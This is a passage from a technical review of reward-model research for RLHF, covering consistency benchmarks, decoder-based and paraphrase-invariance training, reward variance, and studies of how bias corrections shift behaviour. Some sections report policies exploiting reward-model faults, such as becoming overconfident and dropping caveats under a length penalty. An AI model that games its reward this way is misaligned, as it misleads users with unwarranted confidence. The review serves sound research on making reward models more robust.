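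Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, add no new comparisons to the reward model's training data. They first train a separate decoder to reconstruct an instruction's embedding from a response, on the theory that a good response reveals what the question was. If d(r) is the decoder's guess and e(I) the true embedding, the error is

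s(I, r) = ‖d(r) − e(I)‖² = ‖d(r)‖² − 2 d(r)·e(I) + ‖e(I)‖²

The first term on the right depends only on the response, and the last depends only on the instruction. The middle term measures how well the response fits the instruction, which f(r) + g(I) leaves out.

The error then enters the ranking loss:

L = −log σ( R(I, r⁺) − R(I, r⁻) + k[ s(I, r⁺) − s(I, r⁻) ] )

When the preferred response has the lower error, the bracket is negative, so the reward model needs a wider score gap to reach the same loss. In theory, the trained model's score equals the ordinary score minus k times the error.

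One of their tests, which resembles Contrast Instructions, compared lengthened responses with versions that drifted slightly off topic. A standard reward model built on Gemma-2-9B scored the on-topic version higher 50.0% of the time, which is the chance rate, and the new method raised this to 64.2%. So a newer and larger model than LLaMA-7B can still perform at chance when the mismatch is subtle.

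The decoder can't be used alone to judge whether an answer is good, because it picked the response people preferred over the rejected one only 48.7% of the time. Lu and colleagues warn that it may reward answers that are on topic but false. It also penalizes refusals, which can look off topic even when a request is harmful. Lu and colleagues switch off the error term in extreme cases, about 7% of the training data, but accuracy on safety comparisons still fell from 89.7% to 88.2% in the 9-billion-parameter model.

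The next table compares the methods on RewardBench, using Gemma-2-9B and averaging over the benchmark's four categories, in percent.

| | Standard | RRM | New method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liu and colleagues, paired responses | 80.6 | 84.2 | |
| Srivastava and colleagues, paired responses | 81.2 | 82.5 | 87.8 (Crome) |
| Srivastava and colleagues, single scores | 79.1 | 83.5 | 85.5 (Crome) |
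| Lu and colleagues, single scores | 83.1 | 84.4 | 85.4 (decoder) |

RRM's advantage over a standard model ranges from 1.3 to 4.3 points, depending on who trained it and what data they used, so small differences between methods don't mean much. Lu and colleagues weight every comparison equally, rather than every category, in their headline result, a rise from 83.2% to 86.8%. With their 2-billion-parameter model, RRM leads the decoder method by a point under this weighting but trails it by a point when categories count equally. None of the three papers uses Contrast Instructions in its main experiments, so their gains are only indirect evidence that these methods would fix the inconsistency Shen and colleagues measured.

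## Does a more consistent reward model produce a better chatbot?

Shen and colleagues tested whether a more consistent reward model matters to users by training one chatbot with the standard reward model and another with the contrast-tuned one, then asking people to compare the two chatbots' answers.

### The two chatbots

The experiment followed the StackLLaMA recipe, with reward models and policies built on LLaMA-7B. Shen and colleagues split StackExchange into three parts, one for each stage of RLHF. They trained both policies with PPO, starting from the same fine-tuned model. The weight on the drift penalty started at 0.2 and adapted during training.

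On StackExchange pairs, response consistency was 50.1% for the standard reward model and 60.9% for the contrast-tuned one, so the contrast-tuned model still preferred the wrong answer on about four items in ten. Instruction consistency rose from 48.2% to 58.4%, and accuracy on the ordinary test rose from 67.3% to 67.9%.

For the human evaluation, the researchers drew 500 questions at random from the test portion. Raters marked each answer "accept", "reject" or "unsure". An acceptable answer had to address the question adequately, without significant errors or redundant information. Raters also chose between the two answers or declared a tie. A second panel of three people with expertise in computer science repeated both exercises.

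Raters also scored relevance (whether the answer is on topic), usefulness (whether it is useful and direct) and factuality, giving each 0%, 50% or 100%. GPT-4 graded both chatbots on MT-Bench.

| | Standard | Contrast-tuned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preferred, first panel | 31.1% | 42.2% |
| Preferred, second panel | 31.8% | 43.2% |
| Accepted, first panel | 44.0% | 52.0% |
| Accepted, second panel | 45.8% | 50.0% |
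| Rejected, first panel | 26.0% | 28.0% |
| Rejected, second panel | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Relevance | 92.4% | 92.2% |
| Usefulness | 50.9% | 57.8% |
| Factuality | 49.1% | 50.0% |
| MT-Bench, one turn | 3.44 | 3.89 |
| MT-Bench, several turns | 2.39 | 3.18 |

The remaining 26.7% of judgments in the first panel's comparison were "unsure". The usefulness gain is statistically significant (p < 0.01 in a paired t-test). The two rounds of human evaluation agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.94 for relevance, 0.88 for usefulness and 0.79 for factuality.

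The MT-Bench gains are encouraging because the test doesn't use StackExchange questions, though both chatbots scored poorly on it. The acceptance figures are less impressive than they look because both panels also rejected the contrast-tuned chatbot's answers slightly more often. Its higher acceptance rate came entirely from fewer "unsure" verdicts.

### How far the comparison goes

It isn't clear how many judgments the preference figures are based on. They can't come from one judgment on each of 500 questions, because 31.1% of 500 is 155.5. The first panel's three percentages fit 1,500 judgments, which three raters per question would produce, but they also fit 45 (19 wins, 14 losses and 12 unsure), and a lead that small could easily be luck.

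The usefulness test is firmer, but it only accounts for variation between questions. PPO runs that differ only in their random seed can produce different policies, and Shen and colleagues report one policy for each reward model. Their introduction claims that the more inconsistent the reward model is, the more likely the chatbot is to give "inaccurate or less useful responses". Two chatbots are too few to establish this trend, and the factuality scores provide almost no evidence that responses become less accurate.

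Contrast tuning also gave one reward model more training data, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the extra data from the effect of the contrast format. A fairer control would have been trained on the same number of extra ordinary comparisons. The tiny gain on the ordinary test does suggest that the extra data didn't make the reward model much better in general.

The chatbot trained with the contrast-tuned reward model didn't give more relevant answers, as it should have if that reward model is better at matching answers to questions. One possible reason is that relevance had little room to rise from 92.4%. The criterion is also loose, since "Random Access Memory" is on topic for a question about ROM, so better matching might improve usefulness instead.

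The chatbot may also have improved because it rambled less. Shen and colleagues observe that the standard chatbot's answers tend to become less useful as they go on. In one programming example, its answer continues into invented comments from other users, including one thanking the author. The contrast-tuned chatbot gives shorter answers there and in the printed examples about lemonade, a Dell recovery partition and learning Salesforce. Shorter answers aren't always better, since the Salesforce one is little more than a link to a beginner's guide. But raters were told to count redundant information against an answer, and the paper doesn't report average lengths.

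Contrast tuning could plausibly have this effect. Its paired examples rank the same two responses in opposite orders, so length doesn't help identify the right one. The extra examples may therefore have weakened a preference for long answers without teaching the reward model much about whether a response fits its instruction.

This experiment did not use ConvexDA or RewardFusion. The closest evidence for them comes from comparing reward scores with human quality ratings on the Twitter and RealSumm datasets. Using both methods raised the rank correlation from 0.456 to 0.597 on one dataset and from 0.361 to 0.423 on the other. The reward model improved, but nobody has trained a chatbot with it.

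Training on the benchmark's format is slightly awkward, given Shen and colleagues' concern about Goodhart's law, and it would be a serious flaw if the benchmark score were the outcome. But they judged the chatbot by people's opinions of its answers, and they had not trained the reward model on those opinions. This makes the experiment a reasonable test of contrast tuning as a training method. It is a weaker test of whether consistency scores predict chatbot quality, because a reward model that reaches 60% by training on the format may differ from one that reaches 60% without it.

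### Training for invariance

Wu and colleagues ran a similar test for invariance to rewording. They trained a reward model on HelpSteer2 and had the language model Llama-3-70B-Instruct paraphrase each response. For an instruction I, a response r with human rating s, and a paraphrase r̃, the loss is

L = ( R(I, r) − s )² + α ( R(I, r) − R(I, r̃) )²

The first term penalizes the difference between the score and the human rating, and the second penalizes the difference between the two scores. Suppose the rating is 0.8 and the reward model gives the original 0.7 and the paraphrase 0.5 (invented numbers). The first term is then 0.01, and the second is 0.04 before weighting and 0.4 with α = 10, the value Wu and colleagues used, so most of the loss comes from the difference between the two scores.

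They call the result a regularized reward model. The next table shows its percent accuracy on the original RewardBench comparisons and on the reworded or otherwise altered versions in reWordBench.

| | Original, standard | Original, regularized | Altered, standard | Altered, regularized |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chat | 93.6 | 90.5 | 78.3 | 82.6 |
| Difficult chat | 70.6 | 66.4 | 54.1 | 57.7 |
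| Safety | 84.6 | 78.9 | 75.3 | 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 84.9 | 65.9 | 69.1 |

The alterations include typos, extra quotation marks and renamed variables in code, although the reward model was trained only on paraphrases. Accuracy still fell on altered inputs, but by less in every category. In ordinary chat, the drop shrank from 15.3 points to 7.9. Adding the paraphrases as extra training examples reduced it only to 12.2, so the second term of the loss helps more than extra data alone.

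Wu and colleagues then used the reward models to improve a chatbot in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the chatbot generated 64 responses to each instruction and the reward model picked the best one. They also fine-tuned the chatbot on responses picked this way, after which it answered each new instruction once. In every setting, Llama-3-70B-Instruct more often chose the responses obtained with the regularized reward model, in up to 59% of cases. Stricter control for length didn't change the overall result.

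So a reward model with lower accuracy on the original benchmark led to better answers. This supports the idea that faults in a reward model affect the chatbot, though Shen and colleagues studied a different fault. But the evidence has gaps. The language model that wrote the paraphrases also judged the answers, with no human judges. The chatbot comparison used the standard reward model as its baseline, not the one trained with paraphrases as extra data. Neither method involved reinforcement learning, which can keep pushing a policy towards answers that the reward model wrongly scores highly.

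### Why a better score may not mean a better chatbot

Chen, Zhu and colleagues reported in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) that moderately accurate reward models produced better policies than the most accurate ones. They used T5, a family of fairly small language models, and a dataset of long answers to ambiguous factual questions. They trained their reward models for different numbers of steps, so accuracy ranged from 49% to 69% for judging relevance, 64% to 77% for factuality and 44% to 70% for completeness. For each task, the best policy came from a reward model with an accuracy between these extremes.

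This is weaker evidence than the title suggests. Other reward models, with accuracies between about 70% and 78%, scored the policies, and no people checked the results. There is also a selection effect, because if twenty reward models were equally good for training, the most accurate one would produce the best policy only one time in twenty. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they tested one dataset, one family of policies and one reward model architecture.

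Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, offer a better explanation of how accuracy and usefulness can come apart. Accuracy counts how often the better response gets the higher score, but ignores by how much. The policy learns from the differences between its responses' scores, so if they are all nearly equal, it gets little indication of which way to change. The relevant quantity is the reward variance,

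V = E[ ( R(I, r) − R̄(I) )² ]

where the responses r come from the policy and R̄(I) is their average score. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to V^(−1/3), with V averaged over the training instructions.

Suppose a policy is equally likely to give three responses, and one reward model scores them 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 while another scores them 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. Both models rank the responses the same way, but the first model's variance is 1,600 times the second's, so the lower limit on training time is about 12 times as high for the second model. Multiplying the second model's scores by 40 would remove the difference in this example, so Razin and colleagues put their reward models on a common scale before comparing them. Low variance then means that a model poorly separates the responses this policy is likely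 to give, even if it separates others well.

They tested the theory with Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, and used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the "true" reward. They trained five proxies on different mixtures of responses. They made a sixth by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing their order, so it was perfectly accurate but had a variance of only 0.111, compared with 0.314 to 0.630 for the others. Training on this sixth proxy raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training on less accurate ones. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of the proxies raised the true reward more than training on the true reward itself. That advantage was temporary, because the true reward levels off sooner under a proxy and may then fall.

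After one pass, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward. Accuracy on the policy's own responses had a correlation of −0.28, and an average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. The negative correlation may not hold generally, because there were few reward models and one was built to be accurate but slow. In a second experiment with four public reward models, training with the highest-variance model increased that model's own score the most, but the model was too inaccurate for the true reward to rise as much. The best reward model also depended on the starting policy.

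This matters for Contrast Instructions because response and instruction consistency, like accuracy, depend only on which score is higher, not on the size of the gap. If the policy rarely answers the wrong question, contrast tuning may also add little variance to the reward scores of its responses.

The match between reward model and policy also matters. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a newer benchmark, reports PPO runs with a range of reward models. Six of them shared the policy's model family and were trained on similar instructions. Their benchmark scores ranged from 59.9 to 68.7, but the policies they produced all scored between 59.5 and 60.4 on other tests. Reward models from a different family, or trained on different instructions, could do well on the benchmark and still produce weaker policies. Shen et al. avoided this mismatch because their reward models and policies all started from LLaMA-7B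 and were trained on StackExchange.

Benchmark scores are a better guide when the reward model only has to pick from finished responses. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n sampling. In *RM-Bench* (2024), a benchmark of subtle errors and differences in style, higher-scoring reward models picked better solutions to code and mathematics problems. The mismatched reward models in *RewardBench 2* did well at picking responses, despite their weaker results with PPO.

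### When fixing one bias creates another

Even a successful correction to the reward can have side effects once a policy trains against it. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, demonstrate this with a penalty on length:

R′(I, r) = R(I, r) − λ × (number of tokens in r) / 100

They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against a recent Skywork reward model using GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm related to PPO, with four runs at each penalty (λ = 0, 4 and 8). As the penalty rose from 0 to 8, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended trivia questions, fell from 56% to 41%, while the policy's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Its confidence also predicted less reliably whether an answer was right. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change, and sycophancy didn't change significantly.

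Without the penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed the same as before training, so the penalty caused the damage. Lamparth and colleagues interpret this as optimization pressure moving from length to confidence, which reward models also tend to favor. A simpler possible explanation is that the penalty discourages caveats directly. At λ = 8, a ten-token caveat lowers the reward by 0.8 points, so training would favor dropping caveats even if the reward model scored confident and hedged answers equally. The experiment shows that correcting one bias can make another behavior worse, but not that the reward model's preference for confidence is responsible.

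They also prove that no test on a fixed set of responses can rule out such side effects, even if the tester knows the true reward. The proof changes only the initial policy and keeps the reward model, the correction and the test data fixed. Depending on that policy, the same correction can succeed, succeed with a side effect, shift the bias elsewhere or overcorrect. The remedy is to compare the responses of policies trained with and without the correction on several features at once. They surveyed 30 published works on bias correction, and none reports enough to do this.

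This doesn't mean such corrections usually fail. When Lamparth and colleagues retested one published method, it still helped with four of five reward models. Li et al. (2026), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, reduced biases towards length, sycophancy and format, and found RLHF results improved on a range of benchmarks.

Nobody seems to have looked for a similar shift after contrast tuning. Shen and colleagues did examine trained policies, and the factuality scores show no sign of a loss like the one on TriviaQA. But the paper doesn't report how long the answers were or how confident they sounded.
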